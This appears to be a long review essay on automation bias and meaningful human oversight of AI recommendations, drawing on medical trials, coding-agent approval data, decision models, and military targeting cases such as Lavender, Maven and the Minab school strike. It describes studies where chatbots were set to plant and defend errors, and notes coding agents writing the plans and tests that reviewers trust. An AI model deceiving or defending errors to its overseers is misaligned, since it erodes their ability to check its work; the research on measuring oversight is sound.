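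The most experienced readers lost 37 points on mammograms and nothing on aneurysms. Chance may explain some of that difference, since each aneurysm percentage is based on only 30 ratings. The tasks also differ. A reader can look at the vessel the AI has marked and see whether it bulges, and a senior reader knows the harmless shapes that look like aneurysms. A BI-RADS category is a graded judgement, and an image may not show which of two adjacent grades is right. Expertise probably protects operators best when they can check the recommendation against something definite.

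It can also build up fairly early in a career. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a simulation with 20 radiology residents in which misleading AI output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on cancers. Residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging held steady, although the rotation had not taught them about AI.

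But expertise helps only with what the operator looks at. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Eye tracking showed that they looked at those cancers less often and for less time. Experts may also resist AI advice too much. According to Medical Economics, algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. The veterans who ignored false aneurysm findings may have had better judgement, or they may have ignored the AI whether or not it was right. Their response to false findings alone can't show which.

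### Courses about AI

Teaching doctors about AI itself has so far looked less protective. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what chatbots can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients, and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

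Blinded reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning at an average of 84.9% in the group whose recommendations had no planted errors and 73.3% in the group whose recommendations did. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The share of cases with the right leading diagnosis was 90.5% in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Consulting the chatbot was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

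The average also understates the harm from flawed advice, because three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups. If the whole loss came from the three flawed ones, the doctors lost about 28 points on those cases. The trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without the course, but twenty hours of instruction were clearly not enough to prevent the loss. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that chatbots are harder to resist than older software because they write so fluently, but found no study that tested this directly.

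A second trial kept the training constant and changed what doctors saw when they made their decisions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) randomised 72 AI-trained doctors to see ChatGPT's recommendations either alone or with two additions: the chatbot's overall accuracy on a benchmark, and a green, amber or red rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. Three of the six recommendations again contained serious errors. Doctors who saw the additions scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

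This fits Wang's finding that people need to know which recommendations to doubt, although the trial tested the two additions together, so we can't tell which one worked. It also fits Skitka's finding, since the only training that helped her students was specific instruction about the two kinds of error. But the traffic light is a machine's recommendation about whether to trust another machine. A doctor who reopens the case when the light turns red is deciding, while one who accepts on green and rejects on red has only changed which system she ratifies. Her score would still improve if the lights were mostly right.

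### What happens to skill

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft that researchers still cite. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over is harder than routine work because failures are unusual and often urgent. Operators kept their skills by doing routine work, so after years of watching, an experienced operator may be out of practice when the machine fails. Bainbridge also pointed out that early automated plants relied on people who had learned the job by hand, a chance later generations would not have. Plants whose automation rarely fails may therefore need to spend the most on training.

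An operator who approves recommendations loses the ability to decide when she loses her skill. She can still look at the evidence, but she no longer has much chance of catching an error.

Colonoscopy has become the main test of this worry. AI software can mark possible polyps on the video as the doctor withdraws the instrument, and doctors already track how often they find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The study compared only examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the software arrived and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the researchers said in The Hospitalist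 that they had expected experienced clinicians to be less affected.

A drop of six points in three months would be a remarkably fast loss of skill, and it has other possible explanations. The study was observational, and the patients before and after differed in sex and sedation use. The researchers adjusted for some differences, but Zhou thinks others probably remain and notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload may explain the drop. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which surprised the researchers. Some of that could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to fall back toward the average.

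A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of the software, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. The rate for experienced doctors hardly changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

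Both studies may be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors on unaided examinations during a period when they used AI for others, while Pedersen and colleagues tested them after the AI was gone. Doctors who expect help with the next patient may search less carefully on this one, then return to searching carefully once the help is gone. In that case, the Polish doctors had lost some vigilance but kept their skill. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the AI, since it did not improve their detection rate, and so had no loss of skill to show.

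For the experienced group in the Norwegian study, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio between the first and last phases runs from 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes a lasting drop as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 but not a smaller one. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. Neither study tests Bainbridge's point about generations, because nobody in them had learned the procedure with AI from the start. Even the "inexperienced" Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

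### Approving more and interrupting more

Coding agents let researchers study repeated use over hundreds of sessions. A coding agent carries out a programming task through many small actions, such as editing a file or running a command. The user can approve each action or turn on automatic approval. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users ran it with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

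If oversight is measured by individual approvals, these users oversee less as they gain experience, because nobody checks an automatically approved action before it happens. Anthropic instead interprets the figures as a change of strategy, from checking each step (acting as a "gate", in Baum and Laux's terms) to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong (acting as a "switch").

Anthropic's reading has some merit. An interruption, unlike an approval, usually means that the user saw something and changed what happened next. Step-by-step approval also protects less than it appears to. Someone who faces 200 prompts in an afternoon and reads one in ten carefully has about a 10% chance of examining any particular harmful action, even though she formally approves every prompt. She might well catch more if she spent the same attention on the agent's overall direction instead of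 approving each step.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks, though. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it. Once approval is automatic, she has to interrupt, so the same number of objections would produce more interruptions. Experienced users may also give the agent longer and harder tasks, in which more goes wrong. People who found the agent unreliable may have quit before they became experienced. The averages alone also don't show that the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt, since some users may be watching closely while others have stopped watching.

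Automatic approval with active monitoring is best understood as a different kind of oversight, and whether it is worse depends mainly on whether the user can undo the action. A user who notices a bad file edit ten minutes later can restore the old version, but if the agent has deleted a live database or emailed a customer, only a check beforehand would have helped. A careful user could approve edits automatically and check deletions and messages manually. She would then have made one real decision, about which kinds of action need her judgement, and would openly ratify the rest.

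Interrupting well also takes skill. The user has to recognise from fast-moving code that the agent has misunderstood the problem, and people learn to do that largely by writing code themselves. Counts of interruptions cannot show whether the user stopped the agent at the right moments, or how many bad actions she failed to stop.

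## What time pressure does, and why speed alone proves little

An operator who receives 1,440 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 20 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. Adults read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, according to a 2019 review by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert, so she can read about 80 words in that time. If each recommendation rests on an 800-word file, she needs more than three minutes just to read it.

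Comparing the time an operator took with the minimum needed to open and read the evidence can prove that the operator ratified, because nobody can assess evidence they haven't had time to read. That minimum depends on the evidence. People can tell at a glance whether a photo shows a bus, but they need longer to assess a medical history. Doctors at the US insurer Cigna reportedly averaged 1.2 seconds per claim, which is too little time to read a file or even a summary of one.

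Averages can also mislead. The operator with 1,440 recommendations could approve 1,400 of them in ten seconds each and still have just over six minutes for each of the other 40. If those 40 were the cases that needed a human decision, she made the decisions required of her.

### How haste strengthens a recommendation

Time pressure also matters when the operator does have time to look. Psychologists often describe quick choices between two answers with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. In this model, a person keeps a running tally of noisy evidence. The tally starts at a point z, somewhere between a boundary at 0 (the wrong answer) and a boundary at a (the right one). On average it moves towards the right answer at a rate v, the drift, which is higher when the evidence is clear or the person is skilled. Random noise pushes it up and down along the way, and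 the person answers when it reaches either boundary. If the noise is 1, the chance of a correct answer is

(1 − exp(−2vz)) / (1 − exp(−2va)).

Someone with no leaning starts halfway between the boundaries, at a/2. A recommendation moves the start towards the answer it favours, which is how the model represents anchoring. Time pressure makes people settle for less evidence, so it brings the boundaries closer together. The table uses a drift of 1 and a recommendation that moves the start by a quarter of the distance between the boundaries, so a wrong recommendation moves the start from a/2 to a/4. These values are illustrative and weren't measured from any operator.

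| | No recommendation | Wrong recommendation | Right recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time (a = 2) | 88% correct | 64% | 97% |
| Time pressure (a = 1) | 73% correct | 46% | 90% |

A rushed operator who is given a wrong recommendation does worse than chance, even though she still looks at the evidence and it favours the right answer.

The example is fairly favorable to her because it assumes that the recommendation shifts her starting point less when the boundaries are closer together. With a = 2, the wrong recommendation moved her starting point by 0.5. If it also moved her by 0.5 with a = 1, she would start on the wrong boundary and answer before considering any evidence, which is what ratifying means in the model.

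More time helps if the recommendation only gives one answer a head start. It may not help if the operator keeps counting the recommendation as evidence while she considers the case, because the recommendation then changes the drift. Suppose a wrong recommendation changes the drift from 1 to −0.5 and she starts at the midpoint. She is right 38% of the time when rushed and 27% when not, because the negative drift moves her further toward the wrong answer the longer she considers the case.

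In *Automated Decision Aids* (2023), Strickland, Boag and colleagues fitted a closely related model to people's choices in a simulated air traffic control task. Participants judged whether aircraft were on course to come too close, with an aid that was right 75% or 95% of the time. Their choices and response times suggested that they treated the less reliable aid mainly as an adviser, but accumulated the more reliable aid's advice directly, much like evidence from the screen. They took longer when they correctly overruled the aid than they did on matched problems without it. Extra time alone may therefore help an operator less when the system is more reliable.

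Experiments that vary how long people have to decide give mixed results. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues found that people anchored less on an AI's answer when they had more time. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. They tended to stay closer to the advice when it repeated their own mistake, and time pressure seemed to weaken that tendency. A companion paper by the same team reported that time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct estimates more often, but seemed to make the resulting errors worse when they did. Neither pathology result is firm, because there were only 28 participants, but they suggest that haste has more than one effect and that a single model with closer boundaries won't capture them all.

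### Twenty seconds per target

Twenty seconds is also the most quoted figure in the debate about AI in war. In April 2024, +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine, published Yuval Abraham's account of Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to score how likely people were to belong to militant groups. In a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), one source described spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The same source said staff often acted as a "rubber stamp". The Washington Times (2024) reports that Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

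If the account is accurate, these officers decided only whether the target was male and ratified the rest of the recommendation, because nobody looked for evidence that he had no connection to Hamas.

The Israeli military replied, as quoted by The Conversation, that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. Both statements could be true, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did.

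Later reporting described longer checks. A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, which the NZ Herald reprinted, drew on documents and more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. These people said that vetting recommendations from Lavender and from the Gospel, which mainly proposes places such as tunnels and rocket launchers, took from three minutes to five hours. Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation when they call the initial reports of checks lasting seconds "likely incorrect".

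The Post's article supports that verdict only in part. It also reports that the military cut the human intelligence required to back up a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, and that poorly trained soldiers sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. One of the Post's sources said that at certain times the only check required was that the target was male. This closely matches the original account. The longer and shorter checks may have been done in different weeks, by different units or on different kinds of target.

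The Israeli military acknowledges that it uses such systems and says that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. The twenty-second checks and the relaxed rules remain allegations by anonymous sources, though separate news organisations have reported similar ones. Nobody outside the military knows how common either was. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, says that outsiders cannot fully verify the reporting on these systems without access to them.

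Other figures in the Post's article suggest that a shortage of staff did not force short checks on the military, if such checks were widespread. About 300 soldiers kept its "target factory" running around the clock, which makes 2,400 hours of work a day if each worked eight hours. By 2 November 2023 the military said that the Gospel had helped it hit 12,000 targets, or roughly 450 a day. If just a tenth of the staff's time had gone into vetting, each target would have received about half an hour. Adding 40,000 names from Lavender over the same weeks would still leave around seven minutes each. The estimate is crude because nobody has published how the soldiers divided their time. Still, it seems more likely that somebody judged twenty seconds to be enough than that the workload allowed no more.

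### Maven and the war with Iran

Even less is public about how US forces reviewed targets in the 2026 war with Iran. According to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* collects reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that AI tools had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop notes that he did not identify the tools.

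A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but that is the pace of the whole campaign and is weak evidence of how long anyone spent on a target. Fifty officers working in parallel around the clock would have had 72 minutes for each target, and planners may have approved many of the first day's targets long before the war.

The number of people who did the reviewing matters, and the Pentagon has not disclosed it. There is some reason for concern because Maven is sold mainly as a way to save labour. In an earlier demonstration, a team of 20 using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If the number of reviewers fell in the same proportion as the rest of the staff, each would have a hundred times as many targets to review. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's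 Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the time operators have to review a target is "exceedingly small", but he gave no figure. The Pentagon and Palantir would not comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on how Maven had performed.

Most of the attention has gone to a strike on 28 February, the first day of the war, when a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so nearly everything known about the cause comes from unnamed officials. They broadly agree that the intelligence was out of date. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military compound. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), reprinting the Washington Post, reports that satellite images show separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area as early as 2017. The Post's sources said Maven was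 in use and the building was on an approved target list, listed as a factory.

Accounts of the AI's role conflict. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the reported causes. In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and that human error was the likelier explanation, in a report the Oman Observer ran as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* later cited CNN sources who said senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the warnings were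 part of the Pentagon's target-development platform.

If CNN's sources are right, automation bias is a poor description of what went wrong, because the software displayed warnings and people overrode them. The commanders would have made a real decision to accept old intelligence across a whole list of targets, and then ratified the individual targets. Alternatively, someone may have clicked through the warnings out of habit, in which case no one made a decision about either the list or the individual targets. The public evidence doesn't show which of these happened, or how long anyone looked at the entry for the school.

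### One minute in Kuwait

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are much better documented. Patriot is a US air defence system that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles, and can fire automatically or with an operator's approval. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members.

The British board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply, probably because the jet's equipment had failed. The operators had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet if the operators had waited, because its flight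 path was about to change.

During that minute, the operators had almost no information except Patriot's own display. Their battery was missing much of its communications equipment, so they could not easily ask anyone else. Waiting might have saved the Tornado by bringing new evidence, but thinking harder about the same display probably would not have. A time limit can therefore do harm both by cutting short the operator's reasoning and by forcing a decision before more information arrives, and better training helps only with the first.

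Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, reconstructs the event in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire by itself. When a false track of an incoming missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for a possible launch. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired. The launch required the officer's order, which made the officer a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but nobody had approved firing.

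A Defense Science Board task force that reviewed Patriot's performance called for more operator involvement and control. That is a sensible lesson from these two cases, but stress can also lead operators to reject correct computer data. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew did so before shooting down an airliner in 1988.

### Quick decisions and slow approvals

Some people can decide well in seconds. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about 156 decisions they had made at fires. In roughly four out of five, the commanders had not compared options. They recognised the situation as a familiar type, thought of the usual response, and went ahead unless they could imagine it failing. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

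In his best-known example, a lieutenant leads his crew into a house to put out what looks like a small kitchen fire. The water has little effect, and the living room is hotter and quieter than it should be. He orders everyone out without knowing why, and moments later the floor collapses into a burning basement. He had decided in the full sense, since a fire that behaved normally would have kept him inside. The speed came from years of learning what normal fires do. (Klein's evidence consists of people's memories of their own thinking, so the share of recognised situations is less certain than it looks.)

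Radiologists have a similar ability. After seeing a mammogram for a fraction of a second, they can tell whether it is abnormal at better than chance, though they cannot say where the abnormality is (Evans and colleagues, 2013). A radiologist who spends four seconds on a scan may therefore have noticed something that a novice would miss in four minutes, but she has not searched the scan for faint lesions.

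In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long disagreed about intuition, agreed that recognition is trustworthy only when the situation offers reliable cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through practice with feedback. A fire commander sees within minutes whether he was right, but an officer who approves a strike on a building may never learn who was inside. Hundreds of approvals may therefore make her faster and more confident without improving her judgment.

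An operator can spend a long time on the wrong question. The Post describes how Israeli soldiers obtained real-time photos of people in their homes and used facial recognition to match them with the people Lavender had marked. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed that these people were still active members of a militant group. Checking a face against a photo could take a long time and still only establish that this was the man Lavender had marked. A log of that work would show a lengthy review, even though the operator had spent all of it carrying out the recommendation.

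Slow approvals can also lack independent judgment for more mundane reasons. An operator may open a case and go for coffee, or wait out a compulsory delay before the button becomes active. She may spend five minutes reading the AI's explanation and none examining the evidence.

### Deciding in advance

A quick approval may follow from careful thought at an earlier stage. Burak Oktenli argues for this approach in RUSI's *The Hour That Worked* (2026), which compares two US operations against Iran. In June 2025, B-2 bombers dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs on two nuclear sites in about 25 minutes. The pilots did not choose the targets, the weapon or the number of bombs, because planners had settled these over years of testing and study. By contrast, he thinks that in the 2026 campaign, compressing targeting to seconds removed the moment when someone would have checked the data on the Minab school.

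He concedes that a few nuclear sites watched for years are an easier problem than thousands of targets, and that no military can script most combat in advance. He still claims that, at any tempo, some identifiable step should require a person to confirm that the data are still accurate. CNN's report supports this narrower claim better than it supports his explanation of the strike. If the platform did display warnings, there was an opportunity to check the data, but nobody was obliged to take it.

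Minab also shows a weakness of deciding early. An analyst may have classified the building carefully and correctly at first, but the classification became wrong when the building became a school. An early decision can only reflect evidence that existed at the time, so somebody has to look again before acting on it. The more carefully the first team worked, the less necessary a second look will seem.

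Early decisions also tend to cover classes of cases. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. If so, a commander who set the minimum score made an important decision. If one in ten people above that score is not a militant, the commander has accepted about 100 mistaken targets in every thousand, perhaps after long deliberation, but has not judged whether any particular man is one of them. If the officers who act later assume that the score has settled that question, nobody has judged whether the man is a militant.

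This arrangement can be defensible when errors do little harm and can be reversed, as with a spam filter, but it is much harder to defend when each error kills someone and an officer could have looked at the individual case.

### When review adds nothing

In some settings, requiring a person's approval may do no good. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the US Air Force's special operations command, credits AI with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute. If someone had to approve each warning, it might arrive too late for the crew to avoid a missile. An unnecessary manoeuvre after a false alarm is less serious than losing an aircraft because a warning came late.

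Rushed review can even make results worse. In the drift-diffusion example, suppose the AI is right 90% of the time. With its help, an operator with enough time is right about 94% of the time, which is better than either could do alone. A rushed operator is right about 85% of the time, so the organisation would do better to remove her and follow the AI.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) provides a more general way to see this, with a formula for the accuracy of a person who first forms a view and then receives advice. Let h be the person's accuracy and m the machine's, with independent errors. It follows from the formula that her review improves on the machine alone only if, when the two disagree, she is more likely to keep her answer when it is right than when it is wrong, by a factor of more than

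(1 − h)m / (h(1 − m)).

When m is 90%, an operator who is right 88% of the time needs a factor of 1.2 to be useful. If time pressure lowers her accuracy to 73%, the factor she needs rises to 3.3.

This argument is sound for an incoming missile, because the defenders have only a minute and cannot extend it. Whether it applies elsewhere depends on who sets the deadline. The school in Minab was a fixed building, and an analyst with a recent satellite image could probably have seen the play area within minutes. Commanders set the pace of that campaign, and they may have had good reasons, since surprise and speed can protect their own forces. Those are reasons to accept more mistakes, but they do not show that a check would have been useless.

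Approval has a purpose besides accuracy. In allied operations, a country's commander can hold a "red card", the right to refuse to take part in a strike that breaks national rules. The commander can refuse even when the machine has identified the target correctly, because two countries can agree about what a target is and disagree about whether to bomb it. Oktenli points out that the right means little unless the commander has time to see the target, the intelligence and the legal basis.

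The case for removing the operator also depends on the 90% figure being right, and a machine may be less accurate in a war than in a test. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards". That check doesn't have to be done within seconds. After the Minab strike, the military quickly completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, but by early July it had not ordered the third, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation had taken its place.

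## Signs that can be measured while the choice is being made

Software can log most of what an operator does before she clicks "approve", such as how long she had the case open, which files she read and whether she enlarged the image, but these logs don't show her reasoning. The most useful signals are those that change when the recommendation is wrong, because an operator who is assessing the case will often slow down, look again or open another file, while one who is ratifying will do whatever she does on every other case.

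### Time and difficulty

Suppose two operators both average 12 seconds per case. One spends 12 seconds on every case, while the other spends 5 seconds on most cases and 40 on the hardest fifth. Only the second operator's times give any sign that the content of the case affected what she did.

A supervisor can adjust for a case's difficulty by dividing an operator's time on it by the median time other operators took. But if the others were all ratifying, an operator who ratifies will look normal, so the comparison times should come from people working without the AI.

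*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured how behaviour changes when an AI is wrong. In the study, 56 medical students and doctors judged whether each of 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Every X-ray came with an AI recommendation, and six of the recommendations were wrong. Half the participants could also open a card with instructions on which part of the image to check.

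Participants without the card looked at the X-ray for an average of 4.26 seconds when the AI was wrong and, by the study's statistical model, for about a quarter less time when it was right. Real assessment should produce this kind of difference. However, the AI was wrong about the same six X-rays for everyone, and these may have been harder to read. The researchers adjusted for difficulty only with a rough rating of their own. Even with the longer look, these participants accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations.

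### Which evidence the operator opened

If an operator can reach a patient's history only through a link, a log of opened files can show that she never clicked it and so did not assess the history. A click is weaker evidence, because she may have opened the history without reading it.

This works only for evidence that she has to open. In the X-ray study, participants without the card rejected 51.2% of wrong recommendations, but they rejected only 17.3% after zooming in or making some other recorded check. The click log therefore shows no check for about two thirds of the wrong recommendations they caught. The X-ray was already on the screen, so they could examine it without clicking.

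People check an AI's answers more often when it misleads them, but most still don't check. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about a video and could watch the relevant part, ask an AI, or do both. With short videos, the share who asked the AI and then checked the video rose from 7.9% when the AI was helpful to 15.7% when it was deceptive. With long videos, which take more effort to check, the share rose only from 9.9% to 13.8%.

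A log can also make an operator look more careful than she was if it counts the AI's own output as evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes experienced programmers who treat a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. A log would show that they opened the plan and the test results, but the agent wrote the plan and may have written the tests too. A useful log would list such material separately from evidence that doesn't depend on the recommendation.

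### Mouse and keyboard traces

Researchers have tried to predict overreliance by combining small actions. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 77 people use a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to include plausible errors and defend them. They then looked for sequences of clicks, scrolls and keystrokes associated with keeping the errors.

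In the trip-planning task, people who relied too much on the chatbot pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less pasted one to three times, sometimes edited the result, and tended to read the task before using the chatbot.

These patterns don't transfer easily from one task to another. When participants ranked equipment, rapid switching between the chatbot and the answer form was a sign of overreliance, because people were copying the ranking one item at a time. In the X-ray study, rapid switching of gaze between the recommendation and the image was the main sign of checking. A supervisor who applied either finding to the other task would misjudge people. Liu and colleagues found five patterns, and none appeared in all three of their tasks.

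The best accuracy figures come from *TraceMind* (Mei, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether people had taken in what a chatbot wrote for them. Sixty-two participants used a chatbot to draft announcements or a post seeking a roommate, then answered multiple-choice questions about 1,187 facts in their own drafts. A model used their mouse and keyboard activity to predict which facts they would get wrong.

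The model's balanced accuracy was 81%. This is the average of its success rates on facts people had taken in and facts they had missed, so guessing would score 50%. Sustained activity, such as returning to a passage, revising it or checking it against the chat, was a better predictor of whether people had taken in a fact than any isolated signal.

That is good enough to prompt a second look but not to accuse anyone. Suppose an operator has missed 10 of the 100 facts in a report, and the model classifies 81% of both the missed facts and the others correctly. It will flag about eight of the ten she missed, along with about 17 of the 90 she took in, so only about a third of its warnings will be correct. The study also measured recognition, which demands less than assessment. A person can remember that the report gave a blood pressure of 120 without having asked whether the figure was right.

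### Gaze

An eye tracker can show that an operator never looked at the evidence on the screen, but it can't show that she understood it. In the X-ray study, when the AI was wrong, participants who could open the card switched their gaze between the recommendation and the image 41% more often than the others (8.52 against 6.04 times per case). They rejected only slightly more of the wrong recommendations (56.5% against 51.2%), and Han and colleagues do not treat this as evidence of better diagnosis. They add that frequent switching may reflect uncertainty or a hard case.

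There is also no single healthy gaze pattern to look for. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* contrasts two studies of computer aids in radiology. In a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, readers with AI support looked longer at suspicious regions and covered less of the breast, and their accuracy improved. In the other study, on chest X-rays, readers also looked longer at suspicious regions, but they took more time overall and their gaze covered more of the lungs.

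Gaze predicts individual choices only modestly. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026), people chose the better of two AI-generated images. Their gaze predicted their choice with 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and predicted their confidence with 66% accuracy. Predicting an operator's choice also doesn't tell a supervisor whether the operator is deciding or ratifying.

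### Questions and confidence

How strongly a request for more information suggests deciding depends on whom the operator asks. Liu and colleagues found a group of nine participants who paused for a long time over the equipment ranking, questioned the chatbot and then adopted its wrong answer. In a log, this would look like the behaviour of a careful person, but the chatbot they questioned was the source of the error and had been instructed to defend it. A request to a colleague, or for another scan, is better evidence because either could contradict the recommendation.

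An operator's stated confidence is easy to collect but hard to interpret. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that rising confidence may indicate rising reliance and may be misplaced. An operator reasonably becomes more confident when a good system agrees with her, but her confidence will also rise if both are wrong. Confidence can also fall for no good reason, as it did among the doctors in the heart-sound trial. Her stated confidence is more informative if she gives it before seeing the recommendation, because a supervisor can then see whether she abandoned a guess or an answer she was sure of when she accepted the system's answer instead.

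### The first judgement as a measurement

Asking operators for their own judgement before they see the AI's answer directly measures the recommendation's influence, whether or not it improves the final choice. Without that first judgement, nobody can tell whether an operator who approved a recommendation would have reached the same answer alone.

Researchers learn most from cases where a person's first judgement differs from the AI's recommendation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts these cases into four outcomes, according to which of the two was right and whether the person changed her answer. Overreliance means giving up a right answer for a wrong recommendation. The paper leaves out cases of initial agreement because they can't show whether the person relied on the AI or on her own judgement. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) likewise uses only cases of initial disagreement to measure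 how often people switch to the AI's answer.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far it moved. They call the arrangement a judge-advisor system, in which a person answers, receives advice and answers again. The weight of advice is

(final − first) / (advice − first).

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of a complication at 40%, the AI's estimate is 80%, and she settles on 70%. The weight is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.75, so she moved three quarters of the way to the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it.

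If the AI's estimate had also been 40%, the denominator would be zero and the weight undefined, so the case couldn't show how far she would have moved toward a different estimate. A small gap between the two estimates can make the weight misleading. If the AI's estimate is 42% and she ends at 45% because she has just remembered a test result, the weight is 2.5, although the advice may have had no effect on her.

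A high weight may be justified. If the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the AI a weight of

s²(doctor) / (s²(doctor) + s²(AI)),

where s is the typical size of each one's errors. If hers are 20 percentage points and the AI's are 10, the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8. At 0.75 she relied on the AI slightly too little.

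Simple thresholds for acceptance have the same problem. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists accepting recommendations more often than the system is right as one sign that reliance may be excessive. But if a system is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and the operator can't tell which ones, accepting everything makes her right 90% of the time. Accepting a random 90% would satisfy the threshold but make her right only 82% of the time. The paper also lists a more useful sign, which is accepting wrong suggestions more often than right ones.

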